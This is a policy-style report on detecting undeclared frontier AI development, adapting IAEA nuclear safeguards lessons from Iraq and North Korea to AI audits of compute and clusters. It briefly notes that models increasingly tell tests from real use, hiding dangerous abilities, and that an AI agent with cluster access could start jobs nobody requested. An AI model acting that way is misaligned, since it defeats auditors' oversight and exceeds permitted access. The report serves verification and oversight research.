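# Detecting undeclared AI development when audits cover only what developers disclose

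## Why a correct declaration can still be incomplete

The companies that build the most capable AI models report some of their work to outsiders, including which models they have, how they trained them and the results of their safety tests. Governments could make similar reports to each other under a treaty. A declaration is any such report, whether it covers models, computing power, materials or sites. An auditor is anyone outside the developer who checks a declaration, such as an evaluator, a regulator or a treaty body.

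A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to report. If a company had to report four large models but reports truthfully on only three, its declaration is correct but incomplete. An auditor who examines those three, however thoroughly, will find nothing wrong.

AI researchers took the terms "correctness" and "completeness" from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. After its inspectors discovered a hidden weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the agency set out to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of what a state declares (IAEA *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

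### What a random sample can find

Checking correctness is fairly cheap. Suppose that a declaration lists $N$ items, that $d$ of them are false, and that an inspector picks $n$ at random and examines each. Any one false item stays out of the sample with probability $1-n/N$. All $d$ of them stay out with probability of about $(1-n/N)^d$, so the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^d$$

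With 1,000 items on the list and 20 of them false, an inspector who examines 109 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA runs the same formula backwards: it fixes the chance of failure $\beta$ that it will tolerate and solves for the sample size, $n=N(1-\beta^{1/d})$, rounded up. (The "about" is there because an inspector does not draw the same item twice, so the draws are not quite independent. It hardly matters. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to nuclear inspection the exact method gives the same sample size or one at most three items smaller. In this example it saves one item.)

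Inspectors may need to measure only a few items. A training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Geist's *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017), works through a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each holding 5.2 kg of uranium-235. For fuel of this type, the IAEA looks for the loss of 75 kg, an amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. To steal that much, the operator would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. To have a 50% chance of catching the theft, inspectors need to measure five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, they want a 90% chance.

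Now suppose that the plant's owner leaves all 100 assemblies alone and keeps another 15 in a shed that appears in no declaration. The chance that the sample includes one of those 15 is zero, even if the inspectors measure all 100 declared assemblies, because $N$ counts only what the owner declared. More sampling, better instruments and longer visits to the plant all raise the chance of catching a false entry, but none of them helps inspectors find the shed. Finding it requires information that did not come from the declaration.

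The formula also slightly overstates how well correctness checks work. It gives only the chance of drawing a false item, which the IAEA multiplies by the chance that the measurement will then show the item to be false. That second chance can be high for uranium, but it is less certain for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected even in a model the auditor examined.

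### How developers make a frontier model

A list of AI models is harder to draw up than a list of fuel assemblies because of how developers make the models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its training examples.

Researchers experiment with designs and mixtures of data, usually on smaller models, before they commit to a big one. Then, in pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

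Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for a particular use. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on narrower data (such as a collection of radiological images), or rewards it for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Staff may then use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, whether or not the company later releases it to the public. Companies also keep updating their models after release, often by more fine-tuning.

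The version that a developer hands over for an audit, here called the submitted model, is one of many related models. The developer also has the experiments that led to it, its checkpoints, the base model without the later safeguards, variants for particular customers, and perhaps a stronger successor that only employees use. A product's name does not show which of these is meant. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know least about the systems that companies use only internally.

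An undeclared model is easier to hide than undeclared nuclear fuel assemblies because it needs only disk space, not a building. The computation that produced the model is much harder to hide, so most proposals for checking whether a declaration is complete start with that computation.

### Compute, chips and clusters

Compute is computing power used to train or run AI. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. It is also common to count in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour. (The word "compute" can mean the hardware too, or its speed in operations per second, which causes some confusion.)

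AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Engineers mount them in servers and link the servers into clusters. A cluster is a set of AI chips under one controller that can work on one job, called a workload. A workload may be training or inference (running a trained model, for instance to answer users' requests). A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

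*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND with outside co-authors, uses "large-scale" only for AI work that takes thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would provide 10.8 million chip-hours. At the chip's peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which real jobs do not reach, that is nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

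The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, supports counting compute partly because large-scale compute is physical enough to detect and outsiders can measure it. Baker and colleagues compare compute with the alternatives. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity leaves a large footprint but has countless other uses, so an auditor who tried to account for all of it would have to pry into much that has nothing to do with AI. High-end AI chips are bulky in large numbers and fairly specialised.

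### Four claims that all have to hold

Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to AI. In their scheme, the owners and users of large clusters declare which clusters they have and what they do with them, preferably using technology that keeps model weights and other secrets confidential. The auditor then checks four claims that, if all are true, imply that no large-scale AI work broke the rules.

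| Claim | How it could be false | What a test of a submitted model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its declared uses of compute accurately | The training run did not happen as described | Little: the tester mostly takes the model's history on trust |
| The declared models, data and code have the required properties | The developer honestly declares training data that include prohibited biological sequences | Direct evidence, but only about the model tested |
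| Known clusters do no undeclared large-scale work | A declared cluster also trains a model that appears in no report | Nothing |
| No undeclared large clusters exist | A data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, appears in no report | Nothing |

Accurate reporting corresponds to what the IAEA calls "correct", and the two claims about undeclared work and undeclared clusters correspond to "complete". The claim about required properties is added because a developer can fully and truthfully declare something that breaks the rules, hoping that nobody notices.

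Developers can hide undeclared work at a site they have declared or at one they have not. The IAEA makes the same distinction, looking for undeclared production at declared facilities and, separately, for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In its example of misuse at a declared site, the operator of a properly declared and inspected reactor irradiates undeclared uranium and takes out plutonium. A developer that did an unreported training run on a declared cluster between two reported runs would be doing much the same thing. Inspectors would need to study a known site closely to find that run, but they would have to search the country to find an undeclared site.

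Safety testing, which is what most people think of as an AI audit, falls almost entirely in the table's second row. Better tests do not change this because, as Baker and colleagues observe, an evaluator could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested. Testing public products also cannot reveal a model that a company or government runs only for its own use.

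Not every rule needs all four claims. If a treaty only capped the number of AI chips a country may own, inspectors could ignore what the chips do and look for undeclared clusters. If customers only want to know that a company serves them the model they pay for, accurate reporting is enough. All four claims are necessary for statements like "none of our models can do this" or "we have trained nothing larger than that", which are false if there is a single exception anywhere. These are often the statements that matter most to a worried government. A developer that wants to hide something will also exploit the claim that auditors check least well, so checking one claim thoroughly does not make up for checking another poorly.

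Separate checks of known and hidden clusters can miss a violation if a developer splits unreported work between them, keeping each part too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold.

### Who checks whom

The same four claims come up in three quite different settings.

In a voluntary audit, a company lets in an outside evaluator and decides what to hand over. One example is the pilot of confidential safety evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has run with the AI company Anthropic. An evaluator who suspects that something is missing can ask about it, refuse to continue, or complain publicly if the contract permits, but has no right to search. Leaving out a model may not break any promise the company has made.

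A regulator can have a law that defines what the company must declare, penalties for omissions, and perhaps a power to enter and demand records, but the company still writes the declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes legislation and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China under which oversight bodies audit developers and developers report on their own systems. It maintains that this self-reporting does not replace external checks.

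Under a treaty, a state declares on behalf of everyone in its territory, and its treaty partners cannot send in the police. The partners may rely on a third party, as most states do with the IAEA, or inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The opponent may be a government with its own intelligence service and a strong wish to conceal, and Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would work against such an opponent. Unlike the other settings, this one also raises a question of blame, because when a company breaks an international rule, its government may have ordered the breach, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

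### How work goes undeclared

The IAEA calls an activity undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. Such duties are few and new for AI, so a wider definition is more useful. Undeclared activity is work that a developer did not report, but that it was required to report or that auditors would need to know about. This can happen without bad intent.

Deliberate concealment is the obvious case and the hardest one, because the developer can adapt to inspections by falsifying logs, coaching staff or moving the work to places inspectors do not look.

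A declaration can follow the rules and still omit activity that the rules don't cover. Under the IAEA's basic agreements, safeguards do not apply to uranium in mining and ore processing. Only a state that has accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition from 1997, must give details of its mines. In AI, the most likely gap is work below a size threshold. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale work out of their scheme partly to limit government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. Inspections can't find a violation where the rules allow the omission, so closing the gap requires changing the rules.

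A declaration can also omit activity that the declaring party does not know about. A cloud company that rents out chips may not know what a customer trains on them, and a government may not know what a company on its territory is doing. Inside a developer, a research team can fine-tune a model without telling the people who prepare the declaration, and an AI agent with access to the company's cluster can start a job that no employee requested. Unlike concealment, this can happen even when the developer is entirely willing to help. Its staff cannot report what they have not noticed, so the auditor will learn more from the machines' records of what ran than from a signed statement.

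## How Iraq's hidden programme changed nuclear inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In the treaty's first two decades, inspectors carefully checked whether states' declarations were correct but did not search for undeclared sites.

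### Counting declared material, 1972 to 1991

*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the system worked. A state reported its stocks of nuclear material and every change in them, and sent the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors compared the design with the building and agreed with the operator where they would measure what went in and out. The operator periodically took stock of everything on site, and inspectors checked the count by weighing items, measuring their radiation or sending samples to a laboratory.

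The result was a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between the stock in the books and the stock that the operator actually measured:

$$\text{MUF}=(\text{opening stock}+\text{additions}-\text{removals})-\text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but a count finds 517 kg. The missing 3 kg could have been stolen, but imprecise instruments and material stuck to the pipes can also cause a gap, so inspectors had to judge whether it was too large to be explained by such errors.

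At a very large plant, measurement errors alone could hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it to within 0.1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg. Carlson and colleagues note that for some planned plants of this kind, experts expected that accounting could not detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium over a year.

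Inspectors used seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container was unbroken, they did not have to measure its contents again, and a camera could record anyone moving fuel out of a reactor hall.

The IAEA also had to decide how small a loss it needed to catch, and how soon. For each material it set a "significant quantity", the one-bomb threshold behind the 75 kg in the earlier power plant example. (It is more than the bomb itself would contain, because some material goes to waste in manufacture.)

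| Material | Significant quantity | Aim: detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tons (20 tons if depleted) | 1 year |

The deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into something usable in a weapon. The IAEA assumed from the start that the state might have a secret plant ready to do this. Inspectors expected a cheating state to move material between its declared and hidden sites, so they watched the declared sites for signs of this and did not look for the hidden ones.

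The agency's staff knew that a state could get around this by running a wholly separate programme, with its own uranium and no traffic to or from a declared site. Carlson and colleagues give three reasons why the IAEA did little about it. Inspectors at declared sites had no means of detecting such a programme. No government wanted "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" on the chance of finding something. And people assumed that if another country found a hidden plant through spies or satellites, it would tell the IAEA.

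Inspectors therefore drew their conclusions facility by facility. Each facility had its own written arrangements and inspection goal, and staff assessed whether they could have detected the loss of one significant quantity there in time. This was partly a habit from the agency's early years, when its agreements covered only particular reactors and fuel that a country had imported. A few checks spanned a whole country. For example, staff matched shipments from one plant against receipts at another, and made sure that a plant had not borrowed material from its neighbour to pass a count. The IAEA based its published yearly statement on these results.

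### What Iraq declared and what it built

Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Its main nuclear site was the Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, where it had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), Thorne, a senior IAEA inspector who led one of the 1991 missions, estimates that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

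*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors by the American national laboratory PNNL, describes Tuwaitha as a site of hundreds of buildings behind an earth wall more than 30 metres high, which Iraq put up after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. Inspectors had access to four places on the site and came twice a year, in April and November. Between visits the Iraqis could use even the inspected buildings for something else.

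The secret programme began at Tuwaitha and spread across the country under the code name Petrochemical 3. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, describes a complete chain from ore to bomb. (Both led the IAEA's special team for Iraq, one after the other.) A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim extracted uranium from phosphate ore, and Iraq bought more uranium from Portugal, Niger and Brazil. Al Jesira, in the north, processed uranium into feed for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Iraq was building two enrichment plants, at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, and a factory at Al Atheer to make the weapons.

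When the Gulf War began in January 1991, workers were still testing the first equipment at Tarmiya, and Al Sharqat had none. Dillon and Baute calculate that the two plants together would eventually have produced about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. With slightly enriched feed instead of natural uranium, the plants could have produced more than three times as much.

Iraq tried several routes to bomb material, and inspectors missed them for different reasons.

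| Route | What Iraq did | Why inspectors missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets | Built the plants at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat; this was the main route | Iraq made nearly all the equipment itself and let few people know |
| Gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas | Developed them at Rashdiya, near Baghdad, and got one advanced machine to work | The purchases abroad left many traces, but the IAEA was not following them |
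| Chemical enrichment | Did research at Tuwaitha, hoping to supply the calutrons with better feed | The work took place outside the inspected locations |
| Plutonium | Extracted five or six grams at Tuwaitha | The laboratory was not one of the four places inspectors visited |

The calutrons surprised people most, because the United States had given up the method after the Second World War and many regarded it as obsolete. Thorne warns against this kind of thinking, since modern computers and magnets could have made the process much better for a country that did not mind the cost. (Iraq also worked on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, but had more or less abandoned it by 1987. The chemical work took place almost entirely at Tuwaitha, as Iraqi officials later confirmed to the IAEA.)

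The plutonium work came closest to something the old system could have caught. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists, the Iraqis extracted the plutonium from material irradiated in one of their two declared reactors. But the quantity was less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that inspections were meant to detect.

Nobody has established how much the programme cost. Dillon and Baute, who had worked through the programme's own documents, give only a minimum, "certainly in excess of three billion dollars". The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), a short policy paper, puts the cost at $10–15 billion and the staff at about 20,000, but gives no source or breakdown.

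### What the 1991 inspectors found

The ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council set on 3 April 1991 required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons. They also let IAEA inspectors go anywhere without notice, see any document and question anyone, powers that no ordinary agreement contains. Even so, Iraq took years to produce a full account.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What it still left out |
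|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | That it had no weapons-usable nuclear material | Everything, including reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting for years |
| 27 April 1991 | The known fuel, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the uranium plant at Al Qaim | Al Jesira, all the enrichment plants and Al Atheer |
| 7 July 1991 | Calutrons, centrifuges, chemical enrichment, plutonium work and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium | All weapons work and the place where it developed centrifuges |
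| October 1991 | "Research" on weapons, and that it had built Al Atheer partly to support them | How far the bomb design had got |
| August 1995 onwards | Rashdiya, far more about the bomb design, and a rushed plan to build a first bomb | Some details of foreign help and of the concealment itself |

The first team, of about 35 people, arrived in mid-May. Bombing had wrecked every important building at Tuwaitha. During the raids the Iraqis had moved the used reactor fuel to pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors the pits and helped measure the fuel. None of the highly enriched uranium appeared to be missing. Iraq had told the truth about the material it had declared, so an inspection that covered only that material would have cleared the country.

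Thorne reports that somebody had stripped the buildings elsewhere on the site, wrecked some of them further after the bombing and scattered rubble to cover the traces. The team also visited Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make electrical transformers. The plant had a huge power supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory. The inspectors could not say what the plant was for, but they took photographs.

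Back in Vienna, the IAEA showed the photographs to veterans of the American calutron programme of the 1940s. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first mission, recalls in the PNNL interviews that one veteran sorted the pictures into two piles. One pile showed a large hall with high ceilings, for enriching uranium to about 5%, and the other showed a smaller hall for enriching it further. The American plant at Oak Ridge had the same layout. The Iraqis later confirmed that the veteran was right.

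Around the same time, aerial or satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, just after the first team had left. These were magnets for the calutrons. In June, the second team followed them to a military camp, where soldiers kept the inspectors out for three days. By then the discs had gone. The team learned from intelligence that they were at another camp and went there without warning. While some inspectors argued at the gate, two others climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two more drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with the equipment in plain view. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites* reported within days. The outcry led Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, to promise full cooperation.

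Iraq then submitted its declaration of 7 July, which newly reported nearly 40 significant quantities of natural uranium. Iraq still claimed that it had complied with the NPT and that the whole programme was peaceful. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, a 1997 statement by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with the inspectors, put the country's uranium total at 539 tons, including 168 tons that Iraq had produced itself. The reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting before the war contained 127 kg of uranium.

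The sixth team disproved that claim in September, when it searched two office buildings in Baghdad on a tip from an intelligence service. In the first, inspectors found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the reports away and returned only some of them several hours later, but a few inspectors had hidden papers in their clothes. One of these papers was a progress report on Al Atheer for the first half of 1990, which described work on a nuclear weapon. At the second building, the team refused to give up what it had found, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for days, in front of television cameras.

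The next major disclosure came after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials quickly handed over a large collection of documents, which they said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. They also admitted that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make its first bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. Counting declared material therefore still mattered, because that fuel was Iraq's quickest way to a weapon. Iraq's declaration eventually grew from one page to about 2,000.

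Dillon and Baute credit foreign governments with the leads for the camps and the Baghdad offices, but Baute maintains in the PNNL interviews that such intelligence was a limited part of the total information. Much of the rest came from noticing inconsistencies. At Tarmiya, for example, wipes taken from surfaces contained traces of nuclear material that no transformer factory would have. Inspectors also copied the serial numbers of machines they found and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold to Iraq. If a company had sold five machines and inspectors had seen one, they could ask Iraq where the other four were.

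### The Board takes up completeness

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, condemned Iraq on 18 July 1991 for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. That September it asked the agency to check whether South Africa's inventory was correct and complete. South Africa had just accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it later disclosed that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

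Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, told the Board in December 1991 that the agency mainly lacked information. He said no inspectorate could search an entire country blindly, so the agency would have to use whatever information it could get, including press reports and tips from intelligence services. Blix accepted that some sources would have ulterior motives and wanted staff to examine all the information critically.

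In February 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed that the agency could make a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, if it had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activity. The agreements already provided for three kinds of inspection. Routine inspections cover agreed points at declared facilities. Ad hoc inspections mainly check a state's first report. Special inspections can reach places the state has not declared, but the IAEA must first consult the state. The agency had hardly ever used this power, because asking for a special inspection amounts to an accusation.

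### North Korea and the refused inspection

North Korea soon became a test of the new approach. In 1992 it gave the IAEA its initial report, in which a state must list all its nuclear material once its agreement takes effect. North Korea admitted separating a very small amount of plutonium. Inspectors visiting the site found an enormous building, which the North Koreans called a laboratory, and asked to take samples. The North Koreans agreed, though they had no obligation to. Former inspectors think the North Koreans had no idea how much could be learned from a wipe of a surface.

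When a plant extracts plutonium from used fuel, the plutonium and the liquid waste come from the same batch, so their isotopes should match, but in the North Korean samples they did not. The most likely explanation was that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had reported, and so had plutonium it had not declared. This evidence that the declaration was incomplete came from a careful check of declared material, whereas the first leads in Iraq came from looking at places and equipment.

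To settle the question, the IAEA wanted to sample old waste at two sites that North Korea had not declared. It did not need to suspect that either site held plutonium. American satellite images showed one of the sites before and after someone covered it with earth and planted trees on it. In February 1993 the IAEA showed these images to its Board, which had never seen such a presentation about a member state. On 25 February the Board called access to the two sites "essential and urgent".

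North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993 the Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, and reported the country to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. Because that wording comes from the safeguards agreement, the Board did not have to prove that North Korea was making a bomb, or that any plutonium was missing. If such proof were required, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

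Even after the finding, North Korea refused to open the two sites. The matter passed to diplomats, who negotiated a separate deal in 1994.

### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a review of its whole system, called Programme 93+2. It was supposed to take two years and finish before the NPT conference of 1995, but it took longer. The agency's staff sorted their proposals by whether each one needed new legal powers.

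The first part needed no new legal authority. It included analysing all the information available about a state, taking environmental samples at declared facilities, making some inspections unannounced and asking for the designs of new facilities earlier. The most important change was that staff would assess a state's entire nuclear programme, rather than each facility separately, and look for inconsistencies.

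The second part went beyond what states had clearly agreed to. It called for fuller declarations and for access to nuclear-related places other than declared facilities. A committee of member states negotiated these measures in 1996 and 1997, and the Board approved them in May 1997 as the voluntary Model Additional Protocol.

In 1995, the Board said the system should enable the IAEA to verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and so give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The Board presented this as the purpose of the existing agreements, two years before the protocol existed.

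### Did the IAEA have the authority all along?

Some states have since disputed that a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone lets the IAEA look for undeclared activity, though they accept that the Additional Protocol does.

The text of the safeguards agreement supports the view that the IAEA's authority covers undeclared material. A state must accept safeguards on "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the agency has the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to the material that a state had reported, but the other negotiators rejected the proposal. The provisions for special inspections also support this view, since there would be little reason to allow access to undeclared places if the agency had no authority over undeclared material.

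Opponents argue that the Board's decisions on South Africa and North Korea applied only to those countries, and that other statements cited as decisions were only summaries by the Board's chairman. Defenders answer that the two countries had essentially the same agreement as everyone else, and that the Board often makes decisions by accepting such summaries, as it did in 1992 when it found against Romania for secretly extracting plutonium under its former regime. Some opponents concede that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared activity but deny that it may search for them, which would leave inspectors waiting for evidence to turn up by chance.

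The words "in peaceful activities" cannot have been meant to excuse a state from reporting the material in a bomb programme, even though such a programme is not peaceful. Otherwise, any state could escape inspection by breaking the promise that inspectors are there to check.

The IAEA already had the right and the duty to look for undeclared nuclear material, but states still needed an Additional Protocol because the older agreements gave the agency few means of doing so. Special inspections were practically the only way to reach an undeclared site, and they are slow and confrontational. The protocol made wider access routine.

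The IAEA has the stronger case, based on the text and its drafting history. But the narrow reading is not just an excuse for states with something to hide. The Washington Institute paper, which is highly suspicious of Iran, also says that without the protocol the agency may inspect only declared sites. That was a fair description of what the IAEA normally did, and for twenty years nearly everyone, including the agency, had behaved as if it were the law.

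Dillon and Baute blame what went wrong in Iraq on "a fundamental weakness of the system itself", not on how the IAEA's staff ran it. Baute (2004) adds in *Timeline Iraq* that governments generally expected NPT signatories to keep their word. Both men worked for the agency, and their explanation fits some parts of the programme better than others.

The IAEA could have done more about the centrifuges with the powers it had. Kelley (2023), an American weapons expert who was a deputy leader of the Iraq team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Western intelligence services had followed Iraq's purchases for years and that the European press often discussed them. He also notes that the IAEA had no centrifuge specialists on its staff. The agency could still have read the newspapers, asked Iraq for an explanation and requested a special inspection if the answer was poor. Baute agrees that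 open sources would have helped, but says they would have revealed only part of the picture. Governments that knew more could also have told the agency, as everyone had assumed they would.

But hardly anyone outside the programme knew about the calutrons, so the right to inspect Tarmiya was of no use to an agency that had no reason to go there. At Tuwaitha the agency did lack authority, and an inspector on a routine visit could not even walk into the building next door.

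An AI regulator could end up in the same position. Even if the law let it demand any record from a developer, it would miss an unreported training run if its staff read only the safety reports that developers chose to send.

An inspection power can also become harder to use if it is rarely used. Kelley believes the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by hardly using it in some 50 years, and lists only Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 as exceptions. Demanding a special inspection now could cause a major diplomatic crisis, so the agency usually asks for a "transparency visit" instead, an informal arrangement that both sides can describe as voluntary.

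## How inspectors search for undeclared nuclear activity, and how well it has worked

The IAEA now looks for undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, though it can search much more thoroughly where the Additional Protocol is in force. Each year, its staff compare the state's declaration with everything else they know about the country, work out how the state could make a bomb, visit places where they might resolve their doubts, and write a conclusion.

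### What a state has to declare

A state that wants a bomb usually spends years on mines, workshops and laboratories before it has any material for one. The older agreements cover little of this work, so the Protocol requires states to declare much more.

| What the state declares | How it helps to find hidden work |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines and ore plants, with their capacity | Shows how much uranium could go to a secret plant |
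| Research on enrichment and other parts of the fuel cycle, even without nuclear material | Engineers usually test centrifuges for years before they put uranium in them |
| Manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge tubes | A factory that supplies a declared plant could also supply a secret one |
| Exports of such equipment every three months, and imports if the IAEA asks | Staff can match the seller's report against the buyer's |
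| Every building on a nuclear site, and what is in it | Inspectors learn about the building next door |
| Plans for the next ten years | Purchases that do not fit the plans stand out |

The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours strict controls, points out that many of these places support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material. The state must submit its first declaration within 180 days and update most of it yearly.

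Governments have a weaker duty to report private research. A government must report all the fuel-cycle research that it funds or controls, but for other research it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, plutonium extraction and some kinds of waste. This matters little in nuclear research, which governments dominate, but a similar exemption for AI would leave out most of the work, because companies do it.

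### Comparing the declaration with other information

Staff then look for contradictions. If one country reports selling centrifuge-grade steel tubes and the buyer's declaration mentions no use for them, the IAEA can ask where the tubes went. It also asks companies to report suspicious enquiries, because a refused order leaves no customs record but can still show what a state is trying to build. It began doing this after the exposure in 2003 and 2004 of a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

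Scientific papers help inspectors because researchers like to publish. A physicist who writes about separating isotopes with lasers needs a laboratory with a laser, and inspectors can check whether the state declared that laboratory.

Since about 2000 the IAEA has also bought commercial satellite images. These show new buildings, fences, roads and cooling equipment, but not what is under a roof. The IAEA relies mainly on such images for North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. It could still report in November 2026 that the country had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, but inspectors had already known about Yongbyon for decades.

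Other governments also supply information, some of it from spies, which can be decisive but can also be false. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and the agency's staff soon showed that they were forgeries. The practical rule is to treat a tip as a reason to look, and to draw conclusions only from what the agency can check itself.

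### Mapping every route to a bomb

To decide where to look, IAEA staff list every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a weapon. The agency calls this acquisition path analysis.

A country with a uranium mine and one power reactor that runs on imported fuel could secretly obtain material for a bomb in three ways. It could divert fresh fuel, already enriched to about 4%, and enrich it further in a secret plant. It could divert used fuel and extract the plutonium. Or it could leave all the declared material alone and supply a secret enrichment plant with ore from its own mine. Inspectors could detect the first two by counting fuel and using cameras at the reactor, but not the third. To detect that, they have to look for the other steps the country would need to take, such as turning the ore into uranium gas or buying the special steel, carbon fibre and power supplies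 that centrifuges need.

Staff estimate how long the state would take to complete each route, and concentrate on the quickest. A country whose engineers have already built centrifuges therefore gets a different plan from one that has never tried, even if the two countries' declared facilities are identical.

Some governments, most prominently Russia, dislike this approach. From about 2012 they argued that the old rules treated similar facilities alike, whereas the new approach lets officials decide which countries deserve closer attention, perhaps under the influence of American intelligence. The IAEA responded in 2014 by setting out the factors it uses, which are mostly technical. Judgement does play a larger part than it used to, but the alternative would be to inspect every country as if its capabilities were the same, which would waste effort on harmless states and neglect the others.

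### What a cotton cloth can show

Environmental sampling is the most powerful of the new tools. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean square of cotton about 10 cm across and seals the cloth in two bags. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, gives the sample a code number and sends it to specialist laboratories in several countries, whose staff do not know where it came from.

One option is to dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average mix of isotopes. The trouble is that an average can hide what matters. Suppose that a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of natural uranium, which contains about 0.72% uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%. The average is

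$$\frac{1000\times0.72\%+60\%}{1001}\approx0.78\%$$

That is close enough to natural uranium for an analyst to overlook. If the laboratory measures particles one at a time, the enriched one is unmistakable.

A particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs about five trillionths of a gram but holds some ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure. In one method, analysts cover the particles with a film and expose them to neutrons in a reactor. Uranium-235 atoms split and leave tracks in the film, so a dense cluster of tracks marks a particle worth picking out. In another method, a beam of ions sweeps across the sample and knocks atoms off each particle, and a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight.

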